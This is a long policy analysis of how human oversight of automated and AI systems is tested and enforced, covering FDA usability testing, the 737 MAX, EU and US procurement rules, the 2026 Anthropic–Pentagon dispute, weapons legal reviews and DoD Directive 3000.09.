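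The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects a similar final test for devices whose misuse could cause serious harm. Its 2016 guidance recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct user group. They should have the training real users would get, work in realistic conditions and receive no coaching. The manufacturer watches them perform the "critical tasks", where a mistake could do serious harm, and afterwards asks them why they made any mistakes. The guidance sets no pass rate, but the manufacturer has to analyse each error and show either that it has dealt with the cause or that the remaining risk is acceptable.

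A test with 15 people can find many faults in a design but is too small to measure how often people fail. A mistake that one user in ten would make has a 79% chance of appearing in such a test. If all 15 perform a task perfectly, the tester can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 18% of users would fail at it. At the bank, such a test would show whether officers understand the reasons on the screen, but the 1,450 files would still be needed to find out how many wrong refusals they catch in ordinary work.

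For software that marks suspicious areas on medical images, the FDA often also wants a study in which doctors read the same images with and without it. Such a study leaves out the harder comparison, between a doctor using the software and the software alone. Medical approval is therefore a good model for testing whether people can use a device, but a weaker one for testing whether a doctor's check on an AI improves the result.

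### The flight deck and the 737 MAX

Section 25.1302 of the US airworthiness rules for large aircraft covers the crew's part more directly. Since 2013, it has required manufacturers to show that a trained crew can safely perform all the tasks that involve the flight deck equipment. Europe adopted its version earlier. The crew must have the controls and information they need, in a form that suits the urgency of the task. The equipment must behave predictably and let the crew intervene. As far as practicable, it must also help them manage the errors they can reasonably be expected to make. Manufacturers can use analysis, comparison with earlier designs and tests with pilots as evidence.

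The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of a manufacturer assuming how the crew will respond. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which affected how the aircraft handled in some steep manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor measuring the angle of the wing to the airflow, and if that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly.

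Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX relied on pilots to counter a malfunction of MCAS, software that could automatically push the nose down. It assumed that they would recognise the malfunction as a runaway stabiliser, an emergency they already trained for, and respond within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced only the unwanted movement of the tail, not the failed sensor that would cause it. In flight, the failed sensor also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and set off alerts about speed and altitude, so crews had to find the real problem among several false ones. The pilots' manual did not explain MCAS.

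According to a 2020 report by a committee of the US House of Representatives, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session and judged the outcome catastrophic, but Boeing kept its assumption about how quickly pilots would respond. Some of the employees who knew about the result were authorized to check compliance on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but they did not report it.

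The crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019 killed 346 people. The assumption that crews could handle the fault had some basis, because a Lion Air crew had met it in the same aircraft a day before the first crash and landed safely, with a third pilot in the cockpit. The Ethiopian pilots knew the emergency procedure and cut power to the tail's motor, but they could not move the tail by hand and later switched the power back on. A simulator test with ordinary airline crews and the full set of alerts could have revealed the problem before anyone bought the aircraft.

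Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The act requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that move the aircraft without a pilot's command. It tightened the FAA's control over manufacturers' employees who act on the agency's behalf. It also requires the FAA to ensure that assumptions about pilots' response times are realistic and based on test data, analysis or another technical method. This is much better than leaving the assumptions unexamined, but because analysis is enough, they may still go untested.

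The same law barred the FAA from approving new airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern alerting system that helps crews sort urgent warnings from minor ones. Congress exempted two versions of the MAX that had not been approved by then, in return for other safety improvements across the MAX fleet. Boeing and some pilots argued that keeping the cockpits of the MAX family alike would be safer. They may be right, but manufacturers can make the same argument against almost any improvement to an existing design.

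The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI in November 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The proposal builds on a 2024 concept paper that classifies AI systems by how much they leave to people. Level 1 systems assist a person. Level 2 systems work with a person and can make decisions and act under that person's oversight. Level 3 systems operate with little or no human involvement. The paper sets objectives only for levels 1 and 2, and those on human factors become more demanding as the AI takes on more. The agency planned a second proposal to apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation.

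AI in aviation will meet the AI Act's requirements mainly through the sector's own safety rules. The 2026 EU regulation that postponed the high-risk duties also amended the EU's aviation safety regulation. If EASA draws on its experience with flight decks, human oversight could be better tested in aircraft than in banks.

### When the software changes

An airliner's cockpit may stay much the same for twenty years, but a bank's software supplier might retrain its model every month. EASA's concept paper avoids part of the problem of certifying systems that change by covering only models that stop learning before approval. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not foresee in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues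 to learn, changes that the provider described in advance do not count as substantial modifications.

US medical device law has a similar arrangement, but with an outside check. Since the end of 2022, the FDA has been able to approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will retrain and test the model, and the risks involved. It can then make those changes without applying again, but a significant change outside the plan needs a new submission. The European provider of credit software describes future changes in its own file, which no outsider has to approve before sale.

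Advance plans work best when they also provide for retesting the overseers, since testing the system's accuracy won't show whether an update has made them worse at catching errors. Repeating the 1,450-file officer test after every monthly update would take 17,400 files a year, or about 87 days for one officer. A large bank could spare the time, but a small lender probably could not.

Running the old and new versions on the same 10,000 past applications would be cheaper because it needs no officers. The supplier would count how many recommendations had changed and have senior staff look at a sample of the remaining errors. The bank would repeat the officer test if, say, more than 1% of recommendations had changed, the errors were of a new kind, or the reasons on the screen looked different. It would also repeat the test once a year, since many small changes can add up to a large one. The 1%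 figure is arbitrary, but any fixed figure is better than letting the supplier decide after each update whether the change was substantial.

### Who certifies, and who writes the standard

Certifying oversight requires assessors who understand machine learning, the work itself and how to run experiments on users, and few have all three skills. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), citing the Joint Research Centre, notes that no comparable EU product standards have had to deal with fundamental rights, so this is a new challenge for conformity assessment bodies. An engineer who can measure the force on an emergency stop may not be able to judge whether a loan officer is deferring to a score. Notified bodies also depend on fees from the companies they assess, and the Boeing case shows how badly delegated checking can fail when the information stays inside the company.

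Critics also object that industry writes the standards and so sets requirements its products already meet. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that joined the committees in March 2026 through Britain's standards body, writes that company representatives are the overwhelming majority of participants, because few public-interest groups have the time and technical knowledge to take part. In a letter of April 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, raised the related problem that the public could not see the agendas, minutes or membership of JTC 21, although EU courts treat harmonised standards as part of EU law. She closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration by the Commission. She nevertheless asked the Commission to secure more openness from the standards bodies (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance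 transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The objection to industry's role in writing standards is serious, but it doesn't follow that legislators should write the tests themselves. Companies know how their products fail, and the Commission has some power to reject a weak draft. Under CEN-CENELEC's *HAS assessment process (Innovative process)*, a contractor assesses drafts before publication, normally within five weeks. The Commission can also refuse to cite a standard, or issue its own specifications if the standards fall short. Manufacturers helped to write the medical usability standard, which works reasonably well because the FDA can ask to see the test results and keep the device off the market. No regulator has that role for credit-scoring software, so a lenient standard would do more damage there.

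Regulators cannot enforce even a good standard on credit scoring before December 2027. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of penalties for ineffective oversight, concludes that until then only a contract can settle whether the human fallback is real. It adds that a regulator is no better able than a client to verify that a person can override the system. A bank can act sooner by refusing to accept the software until its own officers have passed a test with it.

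## Procurement rules and contracts

A buyer can require a supplier's product to pass a test without waiting for a new law. The two sides only have to agree on the test, and the supplier loses money if its product fails. Such contract terms matter most where no statute applies, as with military systems, or where one does not apply yet, as with the bank's software.

The pressure a buyer can apply depends on how much the supplier stands to lose. A ministry that withholds 30% of a €50 million contract until its staff pass a test has €15 million to bargain with. By contrast, Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) reported that US agencies could license leading language models for a dollar or less. Withholding so little won't persuade a supplier to change its product, so these agencies have to rely on their freedom to stop using the models and on the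 supplier's hope of bigger orders. A contract also binds only the parties to it. For example, applicants refused by a bank usually can't enforce its contract with the software supplier, and the bank and the supplier can amend that contract without telling them.

### A human-control clause in each phase

*Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a report for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, divides military procurement into six phases. The table gives illustrative clauses on human control that a ministry could write in each phase when buying software that recommends targets.

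| Phase | What the ministry writes down |
|---|---|
| Assessing operational requirements | Why it needs the software, which decisions stay with people, and whether more analysts would do instead |
| Specifying technical requirements | What a reviewer must see and be able to do, with figures |
| Exploring suppliers and inviting tenders | Bidders must submit results of tests with human reviewers, including failures, and any limits they place on use |
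| Evaluating, negotiating and selecting | A minimum detection rate in a trial on the ministry's own data, which a low price cannot offset |
| Managing the contract and delivery | An acceptance test, payment held back until a pass, access to logs, and notice of every model update |
| Review | Detection rates in use, compared with the acceptance results, and a duty to retest or stop if they fall |

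In the specification phase, the ministry could write:

> For each fixed site it recommends, the software shall show the reviewer the date and source of the latest image and of the record that classifies the site as military. If either is more than 90 days old, the software shall block approval until the reviewer records a new check. It shall present no more than 60 sites to one reviewer in a 12-hour shift.

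This clause addresses the kind of out-of-date classification behind the Minab school strike. The limit of 60 sites allows ten minutes for each and two hours of rest. A reviewer could still record a check without making one, so the ministry also needs an acceptance clause:

> Before the ministry accepts the software, 20 reviewers from the units that will use it shall each assess 115 archived recommendations under the specified conditions. An independent assessor shall plant 46 sites that are civilian or no longer military among the 2,300 recommendations. The reviewers shall reject at least 45 of these sites and no more than 90 of the other recommendations. The ministry shall pay the last 30% of the price only after the software passes this test. After a second failure, the ministry may cancel the contract and recover its payments.

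The test takes each reviewer about two shifts. A pass shows, with 95% confidence, that the reviewers catch at least 90% of such sites and wrongly reject fewer than 5% of the others.

Suppliers will object that their payment would depend on the ministry's staff, who may be tired or badly trained. This is reasonable, and the ministry can address it by first having the same reviewers assess a similar set of sites without the software. If they do well alone and badly with the software, the supplier has a problem to fix. If they do badly both times, the ministry should improve their training before it blames the product.

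SIPRI's phases often overlap when a ministry buys software, because the supplier keeps changing the product after delivery. The ministry should therefore repeat the acceptance test after major updates, as the bank would.

### What SIPRI found

Goussac and Boulanin drew on public documents, interviews with officials and a closed workshop. They found that states are trying to buy military AI faster by working more closely with suppliers, buying in small, repeated steps, and experimenting with ways to check that a system is lawful, safe and reliable. They also found that states' existing legal duties and policy commitments require buyers to ask whether they need the system at all, be able to test suppliers' claims independently, and make clear who is responsible for each decision. States already rewriting their procurement rules, they found, have an opportunity to include these requirements.

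It was hard to establish whether states are doing so. Britain's 2024 procurement model limits digital programmes to three years, and the British defence ministry has piloted an "AI Model Arena" that tests models for performance, reliability, robustness and security but does not test the people who will use them. In Ukraine, military units can buy directly from an online catalogue of more than 1,000 products. Products reportedly pass a legal and ethical review first, but few details of it are public. A unit at the front can't run a test with 2,300 sites, so someone has to run it before the product enters the catalogue.

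The report also compares nine sets of principles for military AI from governments, NATO and international summits. Of the seven principles it tracks, a specific human role appears least often. A tender that copies a ministry's principles may therefore contain plenty about reliability but little about what a person has to do.

SIPRI's three recommendations are that states:

1. adapt their procurement processes to carry out their commitments, especially when they specify requirements and sign contracts
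2. publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documentation and testing protocols
3. make procurement a subject of international talks on military AI

The second would do most for human control. If a ministry published a minimum detection rate, suppliers could design for it and outsiders could see whether it was too low. The ministry could still keep each weapon's results secret so that an enemy wouldn't learn which errors to provoke. SIPRI proposes no figures and acknowledges that opaque models, commercial secrecy and constant updates make such specifications hard to write.

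### How civilian authorities buy AI

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memoranda on 3 April 2025 that replaced the previous administration's rules (Department of Energy, 2026). The first, M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI. It treats AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. For those uses, an agency must test the system in advance, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators, arrange suitable human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. An agency that can't meet these conditions must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a written waiver.

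The second memorandum, M-25-22, covers buying. According to Crowell & Moring's *OMB Releases Guidance to Advance Federal AI Acquisition*, it encourages performance-based contracts, in which the buyer specifies results instead of methods. Such a contract could include a clause on how many errors overseers catch, but neither memorandum sets a detection rate, and neither does the AI Act.

A group of EU public buyers working with the European Commission has published model clauses for AI contracts and updated them in March 2025. The fuller of the two versions, for high-risk systems, turns the AI Act's design duties, including human oversight, into the supplier's contractual obligations to the buyer. A city that included these clauses in a contract for a welfare system today would get much of the Act's protection before the Act requires it.

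The clauses are voluntary and leave acceptance, payment and liability to the rest of the contract. A city that adds no acceptance test has only a promise that people can oversee the system, and what counts as "effective" oversight is as uncertain as it is in Article 14.

### How "unbiased AI" became a contract term

Governments can quickly turn a contested principle into an obligation through the contracts they sign with vendors. In July 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), issued by the director of the Office of Management and Budget, required agencies to put these principles into new contracts for language models and to ask vendors for a usage policy, technical documentation, user guides and a channel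 for complaints. Agencies also had to make the requirements "material" to eligibility and payment, so that they could terminate the contract if a vendor refused to correct a breach.

The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, followed with contract templates on 20 October 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. The templates give a contractor 15 business days to respond to a written notice that an output may break the principles, MeriTalk reported. They came 15 months after the presidential order and include a penalty.

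The new term has most of the parts of a binding requirement. It has a duty-holder, required evidence and a consequence, but no fixed test. Agencies may ask for the results of bias evaluations, but Vought set no passing score. In R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, Mark Dalton, the institute's technology policy director, asked what "model objectivity", a similar demand in the Pentagon's AI strategy, would mean for a model that recommends targeting priorities. Lyskawa (2026) reported in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* that officials could apply the broad language unevenly and that it could deter smaller companies.

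The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, retreated from similar language after industry objected. Its final clause calls for "reasonable efforts" by contractors to make a model answer factual questions accurately, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The government may still assess a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time.

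A ministry could use the same arrangement for human control, with better justification, because a tester can count how many planted errors people catch. It would need to change the deadline of fifteen business days, because in those three weeks a force that struck 1,000 targets a day would strike 21,000. A notice that reviewers can't detect a certain kind of error should suspend the affected function until the supplier fixes the problem.

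Vought's memorandum encourages agencies to follow it when they buy national security systems but does not require them to. It also expires after two years unless OMB renews it, so a later administration could give up this way of creating a binding duty without going to Congress.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the "unbiased AI" case, the buyer imposed a limit on suppliers, whereas in 2026 a supplier, Anthropic, tried to keep two limits on how the buyer could use Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

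US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a defence agreement worth up to $200 million. Its usage policy for the department had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the department told the company to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but refused to drop those two.

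Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. The company also believed that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

The Pentagon held that a contractor should have no veto over lawful military action. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that it had no interest in illegal mass surveillance or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", WFMD reported. In public, neither side wanted the uses that Anthropic's limits prohibited, but they disagreed about who had the right to rule them out.

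On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies that might expose military systems to sabotage. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military work. The government had never before publicly applied the supply chain risk label to an American company, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026).

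The department had designated Anthropic under two procurement statutes, so the company sued in two courts, which reached different results.

| Date in 2026 | California district court | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| March–April | Temporarily blocks the measures | Refuses to suspend the designation, citing the war then under way |
| August–September | Rules for Anthropic (27 August) | Rules for the Pentagon, 2–1 (25 September) |

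In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, had given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and had broken the procurement statute by making the designation. By then the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery. Lin added that the department could still choose a different supplier.

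The Washington judges considered the other statute. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes their view that a risk depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority accepted that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude's design to stop it doing work the contract allowed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that they relied on the fact that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory push updates. Almost every AI supplier also trains its models and could update them. A buyer can reduce this risk by testing each update before installing it, although tests may miss behaviour that appears only rarely.

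The second ruling lets the department keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but it does not ban Claude across the government. Before that ruling, Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported a fast-tracked migration. The designation stands for now, but Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government urged it to refuse on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

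### Should the supplier or the state set the limit?

The main argument for the state is that elected governments, unlike companies, answer for the use of force. Thayer (2026), writing for a Trump-aligned think tank in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. Thayer objects to a supplier that takes the work and keeps control over lawful military uses, because commanders then can't be sure what the software will do. If every supplier set its own limits, a commander might also have to remember which uses each model allowed.

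The argument for the supplier is that it knows how its model fails. Amodei told the department that Anthropic's proposals were based on that knowledge and did not second-guess military expertise. In asking for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the Washington ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

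The two limits should be handled separately. Whether Claude is reliable enough to select and attack targets is a factual question about a product. A manufacturer should be able to state what its product is unfit for, as ladder makers state a maximum load, and a ministry that disagrees can run its own tests and take responsibility for the result. A legislature should decide how far a government may watch its citizens, because that is a political question. Until it does, a company's terms are at best a stopgap.

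A supplier's limit is also weak protection on its own. Lin's order records that Anthropic could not enforce its restrictions technically or directly see how the department used Claude. The policy gave nobody outside the department evidence of a breach. The department could also buy a model from someone else. None of this justifies punishing a company for asking for a limit.

OpenAI appears to have obtained similar terms. It says its defence contracts prohibit using its technology to direct autonomous weapons or for mass domestic surveillance, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). How much protection this adds depends on the exact wording, since a ban only on uses that are already illegal would add nothing to a contract that permits "all lawful uses".

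### Where contracts fall short

Buyers in a hurry tend to drop tests. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy makes suppliers' ability to deliver their newest models within 30 days of public release a primary buying criterion, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Reviewers could complete the 2,300-site test in two shifts, so a ministry with the files ready could repeat it for every new model and still meet the deadline. The first test would take much longer, because someone has to assemble and check the sites.

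Waivers can remove the protections in a contract. *Governance as a “Blocker”* reports that the same strategy treats testing and contracting procedures as "blockers" that a new Barrier Removal Board can waive. The paper argues that this makes oversight a negotiable exception instead of a baseline. Some waivers are necessary in a war, but each should have a named signatory, a written reason and an expiry date, and the ministry should publish how many it has granted.

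Many buyers can't check what a supplier tells them. Goussac and Boulanin point out that engineers struggle to apply formal verification to machine learning, so buyers depend on simulations and trials, which reveal only some of the ways a system can fail. They suggest that states develop their own expertise or hire trusted outside evaluators. Small buyers could share the cost. For example, ten regional banks could pay for one set of planted loan files, though they would have to replace the files regularly because suppliers would learn to recognise them.

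Secrecy makes all of this harder for outsiders to verify. The Pentagon had not released its planned "any lawful use" wording when lawyers described its strategy on LexBlog. Much of what the public knows about Anthropic's terms came out because the company went to court, and a supplier that accepts the Pentagon's terms has no reason to go to court. A ministry could publish its standard human-control clause and say whether each system passed its acceptance test without revealing how the system works or where it fails.

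## National military rules and weapons reviews

A ministry's contracts bind its suppliers, but its own officers decide what to buy, how to use it and when to make an exception. International law requires most states to check that a new weapon is lawful before adopting it, and some armed forces have added internal orders on weapons with autonomous functions. The United States has the most detailed public order. In June 2026 President Trump told the Pentagon to rewrite it, and within days a Senate committee voted to put much of the order into law.

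### What a weapons review examines

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of armed conflict, requires legal reviews of new weapons. Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, or a new "means or method of warfare", must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the Protocol. The United States has not, but has reviewed its weapons under its own rules since the 1970s.

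The International Committee of the Red Cross published a guide to these reviews in 2006. In outline, a reviewer:

1. decides whether the item is a weapon, or a means or method of warfare, and whether it is new to this state
2. checks whether a treaty or custom bans it outright, as treaties ban chemical weapons and blinding lasers
3. checks it against the general rules, which forbid weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, cannot be aimed at a military target or do severe and lasting damage to the environment
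4. considers how the force means to use it, and whether commanders could then distinguish civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions
5. approves it, refuses it or approves it with limits on its use, and records the reasons

The review has no separate step for human control because no treaty in force requires it by name. Reviewers consider it at step 4, since commanders can meet the duties in that step only if they can foresee and limit what the weapon does. For a munition that searches for enemy radars for hours, a reviewer could ask how far it can stray, what it does when a radar switches off, whether anyone can call it back, and what the commander will know about nearby hospitals. If the answers are acceptable for the open sea but not for cities, the reviewer can approve the weapon for use only at sea. This operating limit does more for human control than a general statement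 that the commander remains responsible.

The reviewer's conclusions can be no more reliable than the test results. If the maker reports 100 realistic trials in which the munition never attacked a wrong object, the reviewer can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 3%. A force that expects to launch 500 should allow for as many as 15 wrong strikes, which might be tolerable far out at sea but unlawful over a town.

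The treaty lets each state choose its reviewers. Britain uses military lawyers at the defence ministry's doctrine centre, the United States uses lawyers in each military department, and Sweden uses a delegation that also has medical and technical members. Reviewers inside the ministry can see secret test data, but they usually answer to the same leaders who want the weapon.

### Where the review stops

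Researchers have generally identified only about 20 states with a standing review procedure. Other states may review weapons informally or rely on the seller's review, but outsiders cannot tell because the treaty does not require states to publish anything.

A review also covers the weapon as tested, but the supplier may keep retraining its target-recognition model. If each monthly update needed a new ten-day review, the lawyers would spend a third of the year on one system. A state therefore has to decide in advance which changes require a new review, as the bank in the earlier example does with its software.

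Lawyers disagree about whether a program that recommends targets is a "means or method of warfare", and a state that thinks it isn't one has no duty to review it. The case for counting it as one is strong, since a commander who attacks the sites it proposes is using it to decide where to use force.

Finally, a weapon can pass review with almost no human control. An autonomous munition that reliably hits only warships, used in waters with no other kinds of ship, is probably lawful no matter how little its user knows about the particular ship it hits. Requiring human control for the sake of dignity would therefore take a separate rule.

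### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The US Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012. The current public version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies to the design, purchase, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. For example, a weapon is semi-autonomous if the operator picks out a particular formation of enemy tanks for it to attack, but autonomous if the operator tells it to attack any tank of a certain model, because the directive does not count a type of target as a specific group.

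The directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and anything that is not a weapon system. Software like Maven, which recommends sites to staff at a headquarters, is probably excluded because it is not a weapon system. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software chain that leads to a strike as a weapon system itself. That would cover the stage at which the target list for the Iran war went wrong, but it would also give reviewers many more systems to review.

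Every weapon the directive covers must go through realistic testing, including against an enemy who adapts. It must finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or ask the operator for more input. Its controls must make clear to trained operators which actions are theirs and which are the system's, show the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained. An inspector could check most of this. But the directive doesn't specify what share of false targets an operator must catch, and it defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives. It leaves the Pentagon's research chief to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

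Autonomous weapons also need senior approval twice. Before formal development, a system must be approved by the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the under secretary for research and engineering. Each time, the three officials work through a checklist that includes whether the system allows human judgement and whether lawyers have reviewed it. Before development, they also check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. A previously approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures have changed substantially. This rule handles changing software better than Article 36 does, although the department decides what counts as substantial.

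Four kinds of system skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- defences that a person supervises and can stop, used against objects such as missiles and drones in urgent or mass attacks on bases, ships or vehicles with people in them
- similar defences that protect remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles
- non-lethal, non-kinetic weapons used against objects, such as jammers

An air-defence battery that fires automatically at incoming missiles appears to fit the second category. A system like the one in the Patriot shootings of 2003 would therefore not go to the three officials for review, but the testing and training rules would still apply.

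The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The services must still test the weapon, review its legality and design it for human judgement, but no senior official then has to verify that they did. The directive does not require the waiver to have an expiry date or a public record.

### Why "appropriate" judgement is not approval of each shot

The Department of Defense directive's main requirement is that a weapon's design let its users apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not mean that a person must approve each shot, though readers often take it that way. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that engages targets without further intervention, so requiring approval for each shot would ban the whole category of weapons that the directive sets out a procedure for approving.

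The directive requires room for judgement over "the use of force", and a commander can exercise that judgement when choosing the area, hours and type of target. On Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale, the directive allows even level 5, where a program acts alone after activation, if the three officials agree. Breaking Defense quoted a Pentagon statement in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* also describes it as an approval process, and says the department is not publicly known to use Claude or any other frontier AI model inside autonomous weapons.

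The word "appropriate" is reasonable because a missile defence with 19 seconds to fire and a munition hunting radars at sea need different kinds of judgement, and one fixed level would be wrong for one of them. But the word must then be defined for each weapon, and any such definitions are in documents that the public cannot see.

### The 2026 rewrite

The January 2026 AI strategy memorandum left the directive unchanged but put pressure on the rules around it by making fast delivery a buying criterion and creating the board that can waive testing procedures. On 9 January Hegseth also ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, observes that this implied a reassessment of the department's earlier restraints. If no statute requires human judgement over a weapon's attacks, then whether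 a "lawful" use must include that judgement depends on the law of war and on a directive that the department can change by itself.

On 5 June President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, which told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS says the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. A yearly review makes sense for a technology that changes this fast, whether the rewrite is cautious or permissive. But the memorandum also directed the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

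A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to ask how the department would reduce the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described his concern about harm to American and allied troops. That concern may persuade the Pentagon more readily than arguments about civilians.

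*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for a modest update because much of the trouble comes from people confusing the directive's categories. The update was still pending when Tan wrote in late July. The 90 days ended on 3 September, and as far as public reporting shows, the Pentagon had not issued a new version by early December. The 2023 text is therefore the latest version outsiders can hold the department to.

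### The Senate committee's text

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. It kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and added that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Liang lists the draft's proposed requirements, many of which come from a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The table compares these requirements with the existing directive.

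| Subject | Directive of 2023 | Senate committee's text |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Required only for the defensive systems that skip senior review | Systems must allow human operators to supervise them |
| Stopping the system | Clear procedures for switching functions off | Methods for a person to intervene or terminate |
| Fail-safes | A weapon that cannot stay within its limits must stop or ask for input | Mechanisms that allow manual control |
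| Records | Technology that the relevant staff can audit | Records of the data and logic behind target selection |
| Senior review | Required by the department's own order | Required by statute |
| Incidents | Monitoring for changes that call for new tests | A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |
| Nuclear weapons | No specific rule | No AI decision to launch or detonate |

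The records and the repository would probably do the most good. An investigator can't establish why a weapon selected a target if nobody kept the data. Near misses are far more common than disasters, and the Patriot crews of 2003 might have benefited from a list of earlier false tracks.

The supervision rule would be the hardest to apply, because nobody can supervise or recall munitions that fly beyond radio range or keep silent to avoid detection. A strict reading would exclude these munitions. Counting a commander's choices before launch as supervision would allow them, but it would add nothing to the directive. The U.S. Senate (2026) draft by Coons and Reed would also have the secretary sort systems by the level of human judgement needed to reduce risks to life, safety and health. If the department published those categories, outsiders would learn what "appropriate" means in particular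 cases.

Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the text as essentially banning lethal force applied without appropriate levels of human judgement. The word "ban" calls for some caution, because the prohibition depends on the same undefined word, "appropriate".

The nuclear clause is clearer because compliance can be judged without a number. It would forbid the use of these technologies for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not stop AI from choosing nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to ban in a separate bill. A president could therefore comply with the clause while basing a launch decision on a warning and a target list produced by AI.

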